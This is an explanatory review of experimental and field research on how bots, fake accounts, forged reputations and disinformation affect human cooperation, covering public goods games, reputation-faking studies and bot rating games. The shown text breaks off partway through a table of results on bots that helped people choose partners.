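# How bots, fake accounts and disinformation affect human cooperation: the evidence

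## What cooperation depends on, and how it can be forged online

Bots, fake accounts and disinformation are ways of giving people false beliefs about the world or about one another. They matter for cooperation because people's willingness to cooperate usually depends on what they believe. Someone who joins a strike, declares all their income or donates to a public radio station gives something up so that a group does better, and most people do this more readily when they expect others to do the same. Collective decisions, which a group makes from its members' views or votes, also depend on beliefs. Voters rely on what they believe the facts are and, often, on what they think everyone else wants.

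Online, one person with a few hundred accounts can fake a crowd that would take many people to stage in a town square, and those who see it usually have no way to check. The cases below start with controlled games involving forged reputations, false ratings and bots that never change their vote. They then cover the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the US elections of 2016 and 2020, invented stories about Ukraine's president, and Romania's annulled presidential election. The last cases concern vaccination, covert AI accounts in online discussion, and how people behave when they suspect that others are machines.

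### Two games

Much of what researchers know about cooperation comes from small games that people play for real money. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) offers a version in which Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each would prefer the other's. Each must either keep their cap or hand it over. If each values their own cap at 1 point and the other's at 2, they end up with 2 points each by swapping and 1 each by keeping their caps. If only Rose hands hers over, Bill has both caps, worth 3 points, and Rose has nothing.

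Whatever Rose does, Bill gets one more point by keeping his cap. He gets 3 instead of 2 if she gives, and 1 instead of 0 if she doesn't. The same is true for Rose, so if both look after themselves, they finish with 1 point each when they could have had 2. Game theorists call handing over the cap "cooperating" and keeping it "defecting". Any symmetric two-player game has this structure if a player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

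The public goods game carries the same conflict over to a group. Four players get 10 coins each, and each privately decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whoever paid in. A player's earnings are therefore:

10 − own contribution + 0.5 × (the sum of all four contributions)

Each coin put in the pot becomes two coins for the group, but the person who gave it gets back only half a coin. If all four people give everything, each leaves with 20 coins, compared with 10 if nobody gives. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three get 15 each and the free rider gets 25.

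In *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (Hoenow, 2025), 144 villagers in Namibia played a single round of this game. They gave 3.9 coins on average and earned about 13.9 each, which was more than if nobody had given but far less than the 20 they would have earned if everyone had given everything. They had expected their partners to give about 6, which shows that people can badly misjudge each other even when nobody is deceiving them.

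### Why cooperators stop

In a single round, a player who cares only about their own coins does best by keeping them, whatever the others do. Most people do not play like that, so their beliefs about the others matter. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play a version with 20 tokens each, in which every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. Some 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Another 23 percent gave nothing at any level. Most of the rest either raised their giving up to a point and then lowered it, or fitted no pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than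 7,000 observations and found broadly the same pattern, with very few people giving a substantial amount whatever the others did.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time, and before each result they stated what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell from 40 percent of the tokens to 10 percent. Fischbacher and Gächter reconstructed the decline from two habits. Each player's expectation was roughly a weighted average of their previous expectation (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42), and most players then gave somewhat less than they expected from the others. In the students' tables, the average contribution was about one token plus 0.425 tokens for each token that the others gave. If all players followed this rule and expected each round to repeat the last, a group that started at 8 tokens would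 fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Contributions in real groups also fell, though more slowly because expectations lag, and the decline does not require any outright free riders.

When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who give exactly what they expect others to give, giving stayed at 8 tokens for good. If a false report once convinced these players that the others had given 4, each would give 4, and the next report, though accurate, would confirm the lie. In more typical groups giving declines anyway, and a false report could only speed up the decline. Groups that cooperate well therefore have the most to lose. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, describes an experiment that sorted 105 people into groups by how much they had given in an earlier game and told them what their new partners had given. The most generous groups kept up almost full contributions until the second-to-last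 round.

People who expect others to give more also tend to give more themselves, but this may be because generous people assume that others are generous too. Experiments that change people's expectations provide better evidence that expectations affect giving. In a field experiment that Gächter recounts, the University of Zurich asked students to donate to two funds for fellow students. Researchers told 1,000 of them that 64 percent of students had donated in the past and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Those given the higher figure were more likely to donate. In a laboratory experiment, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024), players gave an average of 31 points when they learned that most of their group gave little and thought one should give little. They gave 42 when they learned that most gave a lot, and 49 when they learned that most thought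 one *should* give a lot, whatever the others actually gave. Faking a group's opinions may therefore manipulate its members at least as well as faking its behaviour.

Researchers dispute how much of the giving in these games is cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to an experiment in which 74 percent of players got a comprehension question wrong even after passing a quiz on the rules. Players also showed a pattern of rising contributions when their partners were computers, which have no use for the money. These results are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages of "types", but they are a weaker objection to the donation experiment, where nobody had to work out a payoff formula.

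### What a deceiver can forge

If cooperation depends on beliefs, including beliefs about how a partner has behaved before, whoever controls the evidence for those beliefs can influence cooperation. In Gächter's account, the generous groups kept cooperating because each member had seen what the others gave earlier, when they could not have been giving to impress these partners. Online, people get this evidence from reputation scores and reviews, which a deceiver can fake to give themselves a good record or a rival a bad one.

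People also rely on the quality of the information a group shares. Strangers who rate products, routes or restaurants save each other the trouble of trying everything, provided the ratings are honest. Similarly, most citizens cannot inspect a budget or a battlefield, so they act on news reports. False ratings and invented news stories exploit this reliance.

Cooperation also depends on what people expect others to do. In another experiment that Gächter describes, one player in each group of four gave first, and the others could see how much. The more this leader gave in the opening round, the more the followers expected each other to give, before any of them had acted. A bad start was hard to repair. Early, visible signals therefore have an unusually strong effect. Fake accounts can supply such signals by announcing that everyone is staying at home, or that the other side is planning violence.

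The crudest way to distort people's beliefs about what the majority wants is to add fake votes or voices. This creates a false consensus, the mistaken impression that many independent people agree. Experimenters at a New Zealand museum created something similar by hand when they varied whether a transparent donation box already had money in it. Visitors gave significantly more when it did, although they hadn't read or heard anything false.

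All of this depends on people believing that the other party is real and is who they appear to be. A fabricated vote sways people only as long as they believe a real person cast it.

### Disinformation, bots and deceptive networks

Researchers disagree about what to call these forgeries. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. The report itself defines misinformation as false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation as the kind that someone spreads knowing that it is false. Other sources, such as the encyclopedia entry *Disinformation* (2025), reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning to deceive. Below, "misinformation" has the wider sense, which is more practical because researchers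 can often establish that a post is false but much less often what its author knew. The same story can also change category as it spreads, for example when one person invents it and another believes it and passes it on.

Other terms describe who is behind the content. A bot is an account or player that software runs, and on a social network it usually passes for a person. A human-run fake account is one that a person operates under an invented or stolen identity. Bots are cheap to create in large numbers, but they have traditionally been worse than people at holding a conversation. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to write and act by themselves, narrow that gap.

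Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, call a group of such accounts a deceptive online network when the accounts work together and hide who runs them. In their example, paid workers agree on what to post and when, and each runs several accounts that look like unconnected citizens. Some networks are run for political influence, and others only to make money from clicks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks that rely on fake accounts to try to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

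Appel and colleagues stress that this kind of deception need not involve any false content. If one person runs fifty accounts that each say a proposed bridge toll is too high, readers are misled about how many people hold that opinion. But the opinion itself is perfectly reasonable, and a fact-checker reading each post will find nothing to correct. Policymakers have been moving towards the same view. The Council of Europe's *Resisting Disinformation* (2026) quotes an older definition that required "verifiably false, inaccurate or misleading information", then sets it aside as too narrow because some harmful manipulation contains no clear-cut falsehood.

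### From exposure to group outcome

Deceptive online content harms a group only after several steps. People have to see it (exposure), some of them have to change their beliefs, and some of those have to act differently. Their actions together then have to leave the group worse off. Any of these steps can fail. People may scroll past a post, disbelieve it, or already agree with it. They may change their minds about a candidate but still vote as they always have. Even if some people vote differently, the result may stay the same because the election wasn't close.

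When an outcome depends on reaching a threshold, a false report with a tiny average effect on behaviour can decide it if the count is close, while even a sizeable effect may change nothing if it is not. Suppose ten million supporters of a candidate see a false report that she has withdrawn from the race. If one in a hundred believes it, and one in ten of those stays at home on election day, she loses 10,000 votes, or one for every thousand people who saw the report. She would then lose an election she was going to win by 5,000 votes, but still win one she was going to win by 200,000. The same reasoning applies to a petition that needs a fixed number of signatures or a joint project that goes ahead only if enough people pledge money.

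Reach is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it is often the only one available. Jacob Shapiro, who studies covert online influence campaigns, argued for scepticism about their impact at a seminar in October 2025. According to the summary, CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), he said that direct exposure to such campaigns in the United States is tiny, that there is little direct evidence of effects, and that commentators often overstate the impact. He added that campaigns in conflict settings remain almost completely unstudied, so his scepticism is well supported mainly for the settings researchers have studied.

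A false belief does not always make a group cooperate less. The visitors to the New Zealand museum, for example, gave more. Showing that a deception worked therefore doesn't show that it harmed the group.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers observe different links of the chain with different methods. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, describe a trade-off between scale and causality: studies of millions of users can rarely establish causes, and the studies that do tend to be small, narrow or artificial.

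| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | Whether a forged signal changes people's choices, and whether the group then does worse | How often people meet such signals online, or how they react to them in a crowded feed |
| Platform or field experiment | The effect of a change on real users in their usual surroundings | Much beyond the setting and the change tested; platform experiments often need the company's help, which makes them hard to repeat |
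| Survey linked to people's feeds | Who actually saw the content, and what those people believed | Whether the content caused the belief; volunteers may also differ from other users |
| Network analysis | How far posts travelled and which accounts spread them, among millions of users | Who saw a post without reacting, what they made of it, or whether it changed them |

Laboratory games have the great advantage of measuring deception's final effect on cooperation. An experimenter can run one set of groups with the deception and another without it and compare how they fare, whereas an election can't be repeated without the deception.

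Surveys linked to people's feeds improve on older work that guessed at exposure from who followed which account. But the people who see deceptive content differ from everyone else before they see it. Appel and colleagues give an example from the 2020 US election. Republicans, people over 45, people with little trust in the media and people who approved of Donald Trump were more likely to click on one network's posts, and also more likely to doubt that the election was legitimate. Clicking and doubt would therefore have been correlated even if the posts had persuaded no one. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Appel and colleagues warn against reading their own survey results as proof that the posts had an effect or that they had none.

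Random assignment solves that problem, but detecting small effects with it requires very large samples. In the invented election, the false report kept one viewer in a thousand at home. If turnout were about half, an experiment would need roughly four million people in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. An experiment with a few thousand participants that finds no effect can rule out large effects, but it can't show whether the report kept 10,000 people from voting.

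## Forged reputations in cooperation experiments

People who can choose their partners look for those with a record of cooperating, so anyone who intends to defect has a reason to fake one. Researchers have studied this with several games in which players can pay for a better record or lie about what they gave, and compared the results with groups whose records are accurate. Cooperation survived in one of these experiments and collapsed in another, although the two used similar games.

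### Cheats who looked average

For *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (2016), Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini recruited 140 students in Lausanne and put them in groups of 20. Each student started with four partners and played the prisoner's dilemma with all their partners in every round, making one choice that applied to everyone. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors also earned nothing. Each game had 30 rounds, but the students knew only that it would have between 20 and 50, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last one.

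Players could drop a partner in any round, or offer a link to a randomly chosen stranger, who could refuse it. The only information players had about another person was a score from 0 to 5, which counted how often that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. Everyone started with a score of 3. Players couldn't see the order of someone's past choices, recognise anyone from one round to the next, or find out what a particular partner had just done.

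In three of the groups this number was always true. In the other four, players could raise their own number for one round by paying 4 points per step, and everyone knew that all players could do this. A student with a true record of 1 who wanted to show a 3 therefore paid 8 points, and had to pay again to show it in the next round. A defector could still profit from this, because each partner who cooperated brought in 10 points, so keeping one such partner was enough to cover the 8 points.

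In both conditions, about 60 percent of players cooperated at the start and about 50 percent at the end, and the average true record did not differ significantly. But individual behaviour changed a good deal. About 60 percent of the players who could fake their record bought less than half a step per round, and Antonioni and colleagues call them "reliable". The others, the cheats, cooperated much less and bought enough steps to show a record of about 3. Few bought a perfect record. An average one was enough to keep their partners and attract new ones, and made them look almost the same as the reliable players.

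Groups with faking cooperated about as often as the honest groups but earned less in total, partly because the fees for faking left the game and partly because players had slightly fewer partners. Even after paying for their fakes, the cheats earned more points than the reliable players and roughly as many as the average student in the honest groups. The reliable players therefore bore nearly all of this loss, although they cooperated somewhat more than students in the honest groups. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.27 with honest records and 0.37 with faked ones.

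The experiment was small, with seven groups that each played twice. The drop in total earnings is statistically significant only if each group's second game counts as independent evidence, which is doubtful because the same people played both games. A comparison of three groups with four could also easily miss a moderate fall in cooperation. Players chose whether to cheat, and those who did also defected more often, so the gap in earnings does not isolate the value of the fake records. Antonioni and colleagues leave open whether cooperation would have decayed in a longer game.

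Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, tried to settle that last point by simulation. They ran the game for 100 rounds with 500 artificial players, whose rules were fitted to the students' behaviour. The pattern held, with less fluctuation. But they fixed the share of cheats at one half, and the artificial players took no account of their earnings. The simulation shows that the pattern can last if everyone keeps their habits, but they didn't test the main reason to expect a decline, which is that honest players who keep losing out might eventually start to cheat.

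### The experiment in which cooperation collapsed

Horvath, Kovarik and Qiu (2025), in *The Fragility of Reputation while Sustaining Cooperation under Manipulated Information*, also had people play on a changing network. Players saw how others had behaved, agreed on whom to play with, and then either cooperated with all their partners or defected against all of them. With honest records, cooperation was high and stable. In other groups, players could pay to misreport their latest action. Many misreports followed, nearly all by defectors, and cooperation fell rapidly.

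In their preprint, *The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information*, the same researchers attribute the success of the honest groups to two habits. Players formed links with people who had cooperated, and they cooperated with those who had a good record. Both habits require players to tell cooperators from defectors. Once defectors can buy a cooperator's record, players who follow these habits end up rewarding them.

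### When a good label stops being worth trusting

An invented example shows how faking can be a nuisance in one group and ruin another. Suppose a player must decide whether to deal with a stranger who carries a "good" label. Dealing means helping the stranger, at a cost of 2 points. A partner who cooperates returns 3 points, and one who defects returns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the label is true, the player's expected gain is

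3*p* − 2

and this is positive only if *p* is greater than 2/3.

Suppose that 60 players in a group of 100 cooperate and have earned the label, while the other 40 are defectors who can buy it. If half the defectors buy it, 80 players carry the label and 60 of them have earned it, so a labelled player has a 75 percent chance of being a cooperator. Dealing with a labelled stranger still gains a player a quarter of a point on average. If all 40 defectors buy the label, the chance drops to 60 percent, and each deal loses the player a fifth of a point on average.

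A sensible player should deal with anyone who has a good label if there are fewer than 30 fakes, and refuse them all if there are more, including the 60 who deserve the label. Two groups with nearly the same number of cheats could therefore reach opposite outcomes, even if their members reasoned in exactly the same way. Fakes also do damage well below that threshold. With 20 fakes, every deal still goes ahead, but the average gain per deal falls from a full point to a quarter of a point. Similarly, the reliable players in Lausanne went on cooperating but earned less from it.

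### What might explain the opposite results

Neither team varied the features that set the two experiments apart, so any explanation of the difference in results is partly conjecture. The most plausible one is that players could forge different parts of the record. Antonioni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same payoffs in which cooperation fell from 50 to 20 percent when players saw nothing of each other's past, but stayed between 50 and 60 percent when they saw the last three or five actions. Players who saw these actions gave the latest one a lot of weight when judging each other. Horvath and colleagues let defectors forge that action. In the Lausanne experiment, the latest action was included in a total, so players couldn't pick it out even when the records were honest.

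If this is right, the reputation numbers in Lausanne were still somewhat informative after cheats had altered them, because cooperation stayed well above the level the earlier experiment found without records. Cooperation in Lausanne may also have had less room to fall, since it was only moderate from the start. Antonioni and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of the number held cooperation down even when the number was true.

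The price of faking could also matter. Antonioni and colleagues first tried 9 points per step in a preliminary session, and very few players paid it. They expected that a very low price would make cheating so common that reputation scores would mean almost nothing. They settled on 4 points, deliberately seeking a price at which people would cheat but the scores would remain useful. Their finding that cooperation survives applies to that middle range. A habitual defector in Lausanne also had to pay 12 points every round to turn a score of 0 into a 3, whereas players in the experiment by Horvath and colleagues could forge a single action with one payment. Whether that made faking cheaper depends on how the fee compared with what a fake could earn.

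The Lausanne payoffs may also have protected cooperation because a student who cooperated with a defector earned nothing, the same as a student with no partner. There was therefore no 2/3 threshold below which trusting people became a mistake. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a betrayed player ends up worse off than someone who never played. This gives players a reason to stop dealing with strangers, which the Lausanne students did not have. The difference could help explain the collapse, but only if the second experiment used the harsher payoffs.

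A separate experiment suggests that unreliable records can harm cooperation even if nobody lies. In *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic social networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) had players choose partners based on past actions, but in some groups the action others saw could differ from the one a player had intended. Groups of 12 played at least 25 rounds, according to the preprint. The uncertainty significantly reduced cooperation. Players became more forgiving about whom they kept as a partner, presumably because a defection might have been an accident. This leniency, which also benefits cheats, stopped cooperators from forming their own clusters. Given this result and the collapse that Horvath and colleagues observed, it is risky to treat Lausanne as the normal case.

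### Lying about what one gave

In both faking experiments, players could avoid people they distrusted, but members of a team or small community often can't. In *Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation*, van den Berg, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with 870 people, 465 in the United States and 405 in China. Groups of five stayed together for ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 5 points and decided how many to give. In half of the conditions, players saw what the others had actually given, while in the rest they saw only what the others claimed to have given, and everyone could lie without penalty.

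The experimenters multiplied the pot by a factor that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 from round to round. They kept the exact factor secret so that players could not work out from their earnings how much the others had really put in.

When players could misstate their contributions, 77 percent did so at least once. They did so in 57 percent of decisions in China and 51 percent in the United States, inflating the amount on average by about a third of the full 5 points. Players claimed to have given everything after giving nothing in 11 percent of American decisions and 4 percent of Chinese ones. About one in nine players tended to understate what they had given, which is hard to explain as an attempt to get more out of the others.

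Players also responded less to each other's reports. When contributions were public, a player gave 0.60 points more for each additional point that the others had given in the round before. When players saw only claims, the increase was 0.27 points. This is direct evidence that possible lies weaken conditional cooperation, and the difference appeared in both countries. Players also tended to give less after rounds in which their partners had lied more, although they could not see the lies. They may have inferred them from their earnings. If all five players claim to have given everything, each should get back at least 7.5 points from the pot, so a smaller payment proves that someone lied.

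The evidence that groups gave less overall is much weaker. Van den Berg and colleagues compared average contributions when players could and could not lie. They did this in four settings, showing players in each country either individual reports or only the group total. Contributions were significantly lower when lying was possible in just one setting, among Chinese players who could see each member's report. The other three settings showed no detectable difference. The results support the title's claim that misrepresentation "undermines conditional cooperation" well, but a reader could easily take it to mean that groups generally contributed less.

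These findings are compatible. Someone who half ignores the reports won't raise their contributions to match generous partners or lower them to match stingy ones, and in ordinary public goods games contributions decline because people match stingy partners. False claims could slow this decline by making the group look more generous than it is. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the groups because at least one member had stopped taking an active part. Online experiments often have this problem, but the remaining groups may have been unusually committed.

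### Suspicion falls on honest people

Forged reputations also change how people treat those with a genuinely good record. *How Do Dishonest Reputation Upgrading Cues Affect Reputation-Based Cooperation?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 643 participants, using both imagined situations and games for real money. Participants met partners with high or low reputations, and some saw signs that people were dishonestly improving their scores. Those who saw the signs cooperated less with high-reputation partners. They also trusted these partners less and thought them less trustworthy, which accounted for the drop in the researchers' analysis.

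Cheats would buy high scores, so warning people about cheats makes them suspicious of high scores. An honest person with a perfect record then benefits less from it and has less reason to build one. Players in Lausanne showed signs of the same caution, turning down more offers of new links when faking was possible.

A signal that can be faked can be worse than no signal. In *Large losses from little lies*, Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2023) had pairs play a variant of the prisoner's dilemma called Golden Balls. In one condition players learned each other's true gender, in another they learned nothing, and in a third the researchers allowed randomly selected players to misstate their gender. Cooperation was about 10 to 12 percentage points lower in the third condition than in either of the others. Gender doesn't reliably predict whether a partner will cooperate, so the loss can't come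 from making a useful record unreliable. Perhaps people who have just lied, or suspect they have just been lied to, feel less obliged to be fair.

In at least one experiment, attacks on reputation achieved little. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) tested different attacks on an experimental market to find out how the police might damage illegal online markets. Attacking the sellers' ratings did not make the market less efficient, but partly disrupting deliveries did. Buyers may have other ways to judge a seller, such as whether the goods arrive, whereas the Lausanne students had no equivalent because they could not recognise a partner they had met before. If that guess is right, false reputations may do the most harm among strangers who meet only once. Experiments with bots in a shared search examine what happens when software leaves the false ratings.

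### Why so few people check

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether letting people check for fakes would help. In a further set of groups, players could fake their own latest action, but could also pay to find out whether someone else's was true. Cooperation again fell to near zero. Players seldom checked, and when they did, they often checked the wrong people.

The invented example helps explain why checking is rare. With 20 fakes, a good label is true 75 percent of the time. A player who deals without checking gains 0.25 points on average. One who checks first, and deals only with real cooperators, gains 1 point three times out of four, or 0.75 on average. The check is therefore worth 0.5 points, so a player who cares only about their own points won't make it if it requires giving up 0.7 points.

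But suppose this player could announce the result, and the stranger would otherwise go on to deal with four more people. Each of those four would also save 0.5 points on average, so the check would be worth 2.5 points to the five players together. The player who checks would spend 0.7 points and get back only 0.5. The check is therefore a contribution to a public good, and verification depends on cooperation because everyone would rather someone else did the checking.

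More faking doesn't solve the problem, because in this example a check is never worth more than two thirds of a point to the person who makes it. If 40 defectors carry the label, a player who doesn't check should refuse to deal and earn nothing, while one who does check gains 0.6 points before paying for it. At a price of 0.7 points, nobody would check at any stage of the collapse. At a lower price, people would check for a while but stop before the fakes had disappeared. With only five defectors still falsely labelled, for example, a check would be worth about 0.15 points. Real players sometimes checked anyway, and those who didn't may have been too trusting, so the example shows only that checking can fail even when everyone calculates correctly.

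Charging people for information about each other harms cooperation even when all of it is true, because a player gains little from a good record that nobody will look up. In *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014), players chose partners on a network where nobody could fake anything. They cooperated almost fully when they could see each other's past actions for free. They cooperated less when seeing them cost about half of what they stood to gain from mutual cooperation, and less still when it cost nearly all of it.

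So one party should do the checking for everybody. Some review sites already run software that looks for fake reviews and removes them, so readers don't each have to check for themselves. Van den Berg and colleagues similarly recommend public records of what people actually contributed. Where that is impossible, they suggest showing fewer personal claims, since the Chinese groups lost most from lying when each member's claim was shown. They would not expect this to help in the United States, where showing individual claims made no difference.

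## Bots that leave false ratings in a shared search

People who act on a review have usually never met its writer. Biologists call this kind of indirect influence stigmergy, where one individual leaves a trace in a shared environment and others respond to it. Ants follow scent trails to food this way, and people do something similar when they choose a restaurant by its star rating.

Such traces can support cooperation. In the simulation reported in *Islands of cooperation emerge by stigmergic interactions in iterated spatial games*, agents marked the places where they had met cooperative partners and followed the marks that others left. Cooperators gathered in these places and earned more than agents who used other strategies. But anyone who can leave a trace can leave a false one, and software can do so with little effort. In *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital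 environments*, Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave when bots leave the traces.

### The rating game

Five players search the same 15-by-15 table, in which each of the 225 squares hides a number from 0 to 99. In every round, each player opens three different squares to see their numbers and gives each square up to five stars. The table's colours then change for everyone: the larger a square's share of all the stars given so far, the darker it becomes. Players never see the numbers that others have found, so they can rely only on the colours and their own memory.

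A game has 20 rounds. Players add a square's number to their score each time they open it, and they can return to a good square in later rounds. The maximum score is 5,420, for opening the three best squares in every round, and the researchers report scores as a fraction of this maximum.

The stars players give do not count towards their own score, but they can raise or lower everyone else's. Other players' scores matter because the researchers paid people by rank. After 10 to 12 games, the player with the highest total received 20 euros, the second 15, and the other three 10 each. Suppose a player is 100 points ahead of a rival when she finds a 90. If she rates it truthfully and the rival opens it instead of a 40 in each of the last three rounds, he gains an extra 150 points and overtakes her. Rating truthfully is therefore a form of cooperation, because the player gives up an advantage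 so that others do better.

The experiment had 185 participants and ten conditions. In one condition, 70 people played in 14 groups of five. In the other nine, 115 people each played with four bots. Participants sat five to a room and believed they were playing with each other. They couldn't see each other's screens or talk, and everyone had to wait for the slowest player before the next round. A few suspected something was odd, but none said they thought they were playing with bots.

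The bots chose squares much as people do, returning to good ones and using the colours to help them explore others. Truthful bots gave more stars to higher numbers, and deceptive bots gave more stars to lower ones. Five conditions covered every mix of the two, from four truthful bots to four deceptive ones. In three more conditions, all four bots gave every square the same rating of one, three or five stars. In the last condition, the researchers used bots they had optimised to earn the highest total score as a group, and these bots rated only squares worth more than 50.

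### What false ratings did to the search

People who played with four truthful bots scored 0.56 on average, which means the average square they opened was worth about 51 points. Those who played with four deceptive bots scored 0.31, or about 28 points a square. Groups of five humans scored 0.40, or about 36 points a square, and people who played with the optimised bots scored 0.48.

Players grouped with deceptive bots still did better than simulated players who explored the table at random, who scored 0.11. A person can remember a good square and keep going back to it, whatever its colour. Bots that gave every square the same rating were quite helpful, and players grouped with them scored about 0.43. Such a bot might open a square worth 90 in ten rounds and one worth 12 only once. If it gives three stars every time, the 90 collects 30 stars and the 12 collects three, so the colours still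 show which square is better.

The more deceptive bots there were, the sooner people settled for a mediocre square and the less attention they paid to how dark a square was. Paying less attention was justified, but it meant that people got less out of whatever true information remained. Players in the contribution games of van den Berg and colleagues similarly responded less to each other's reports when those reports could be lies.

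### Honest bots, deceptive people

The researchers also classified the participants by how they rated. Collaborators gave clearly more stars to higher-value squares, defectors gave clearly fewer, and the rest were neutral. As the share of deceptive bots increased, people deceived less and became more cooperative or neutral.

Bassanetti and colleagues explain this by what a player can gain from lying. A deceiver in an honest group can follow everyone else's ratings to good squares while hiding their own finds and sending rivals to bad ones, but a group of deceivers offers little to exploit. Players also use the colours to keep track of what they have found, so when the four others are leaving false ratings, a few truthful marks help the player who left them.

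False ratings harmed the search in this game, but they did not make the people who saw them lie more. People lied less among deceptive bots than among honest ones, because an honest crowd was more tempting to deceive. This is the reverse of conditional cooperation, in which people give less when others give less. If the same is true of review sites, removing most of the fake ratings would make the remaining ones more profitable, because readers would have better reason to trust the ratings they see.

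This kind of deception may be self-limiting. In a further simulation, the researchers let artificial players change how they rated after each game, depending on how the coloured table had looked. The shares of collaborators, neutrals and defectors settled at the same mix whatever the starting shares were.

The pattern may not hold generally. Only ten people played with four truthful bots and ten with four deceptive ones, so one person rating differently would change the share of deceivers in either condition by ten percentage points. The optimised bots are also an exception, because they left very reliable ratings, yet the people who played with them were the most cooperative of all. The researchers suggest that these people followed the bots' good example, whereas people with truthful bots exploited it. Both explanations are plausible, but together they make it hard to predict what people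 will do in a new group.

The all-human groups do not fit the simple explanation either. Their members searched about as well as people with one truthful and three deceptive bots, which suggests that the ratings around them were poor, but they deceived about as much as people with four truthful bots. This comparison is rough because the all-human groups played eight months later in a different laboratory, and their members were six years younger on average.

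The researchers also tried to use the quality of the coloured squares, the number of squares with stars, and the player's rank to predict how people rated. These accounted for 76 percent of the variation between conditions, but the model had six fitted parameters for twenty data points. The paper contradicts itself about rank, linking a better rank with more cooperation in its account of the equations but with less in its discussion.

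### How much depends on the pay

Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2023) compared payment by rank with a flat fee in an earlier experiment with the same game but no bots (*Cooperation and deception through stigmergic interactions in human groups*). Seventy-five people received 10 euros each however they played, and another 100 competed for higher payments.

| How people rated | Flat fee | Pay by rank |
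|---|---|---|
| More stars for higher numbers (collaborators) | 84% | 13% |
| About the same for all numbers (neutrals) | 13% | 49% |
| Fewer stars for higher numbers (defectors) | 3% | 38% |

Almost nobody deceived the others without a reason to. Under the flat fee, people gave the worst squares about one star and the best about 4.3. Under competition, they gave the worst squares about 2.5 stars and the good ones about 1.5, so a newcomer who followed the ratings would have been led away from the best squares. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this, because all participants first played two games alone and rated truthfully in them. The two payment schemes ran a year apart with different groups of Toulouse students, but a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

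In simulations, the researchers searched for the best strategy for one artificial player in a group with four others who behaved like the human participants. Giving no stars at all worked best if the player wanted as many points as possible, but deceiving the others worked best if it wanted the highest rank. A player who has to beat others also gains when they do badly.

A doctoral thesis from the same project, summarised by CRCA-CBI, an animal cognition research centre in Toulouse, drew on 16 series of experiments with the game. Competition within a group led to deceptive ratings, but when two groups competed, the members of each group cooperated to beat the other.

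All the bot conditions paid participants by rank, so the finding that honest bots attract deception comes from a setting that gave people a strong incentive to deceive. Nobody knows whether people would exploit truthful bots if they were paid a flat fee, though they would have much less reason to. The participants' lies couldn't have raised their pay in the way they imagined, because the researchers ranked them against the other people in the room, who were playing with separate sets of bots.

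Most people who rate a restaurant are not competing with the next diner, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that competition is less relevant to ordinary star ratings. Its results apply better to sellers, because a hotel gains when travellers avoid the hotel next door. Players of the rating game also saw only a colour, while real sites usually show how many people have rated something, which helps readers decide how far to trust the average.

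### Bots that helped people choose partners

Bots can also raise cooperation among people. For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and put them in 64 networks of 16. Each person started with one dollar and links to about four others, then played 30 rounds of a version of the public goods game without knowing when it would end.

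In each round, players first chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After players saw what their neighbours had done, the software picked 5 percent of all pairs at random. If the two people in a pair were linked, one of them could cut the link. If they weren't, one of them could create a link without the other's consent. The person deciding could see whether the other had cooperated in that round.

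In most of the networks, the researchers attached one bot to each player. The bots appeared to be people and, in the conditions that tested changes to links, always cooperated. Each bot also gave its player an extra chance to change a link with another person, which the player could ignore. One type of bot picked that other person at random. Another offered the chance to form links with people who had just cooperated, and a third offered the chance to cut links with people who had just defected. Each condition had eight networks.

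| What the bots offered | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Changes picked at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Chances to drop defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

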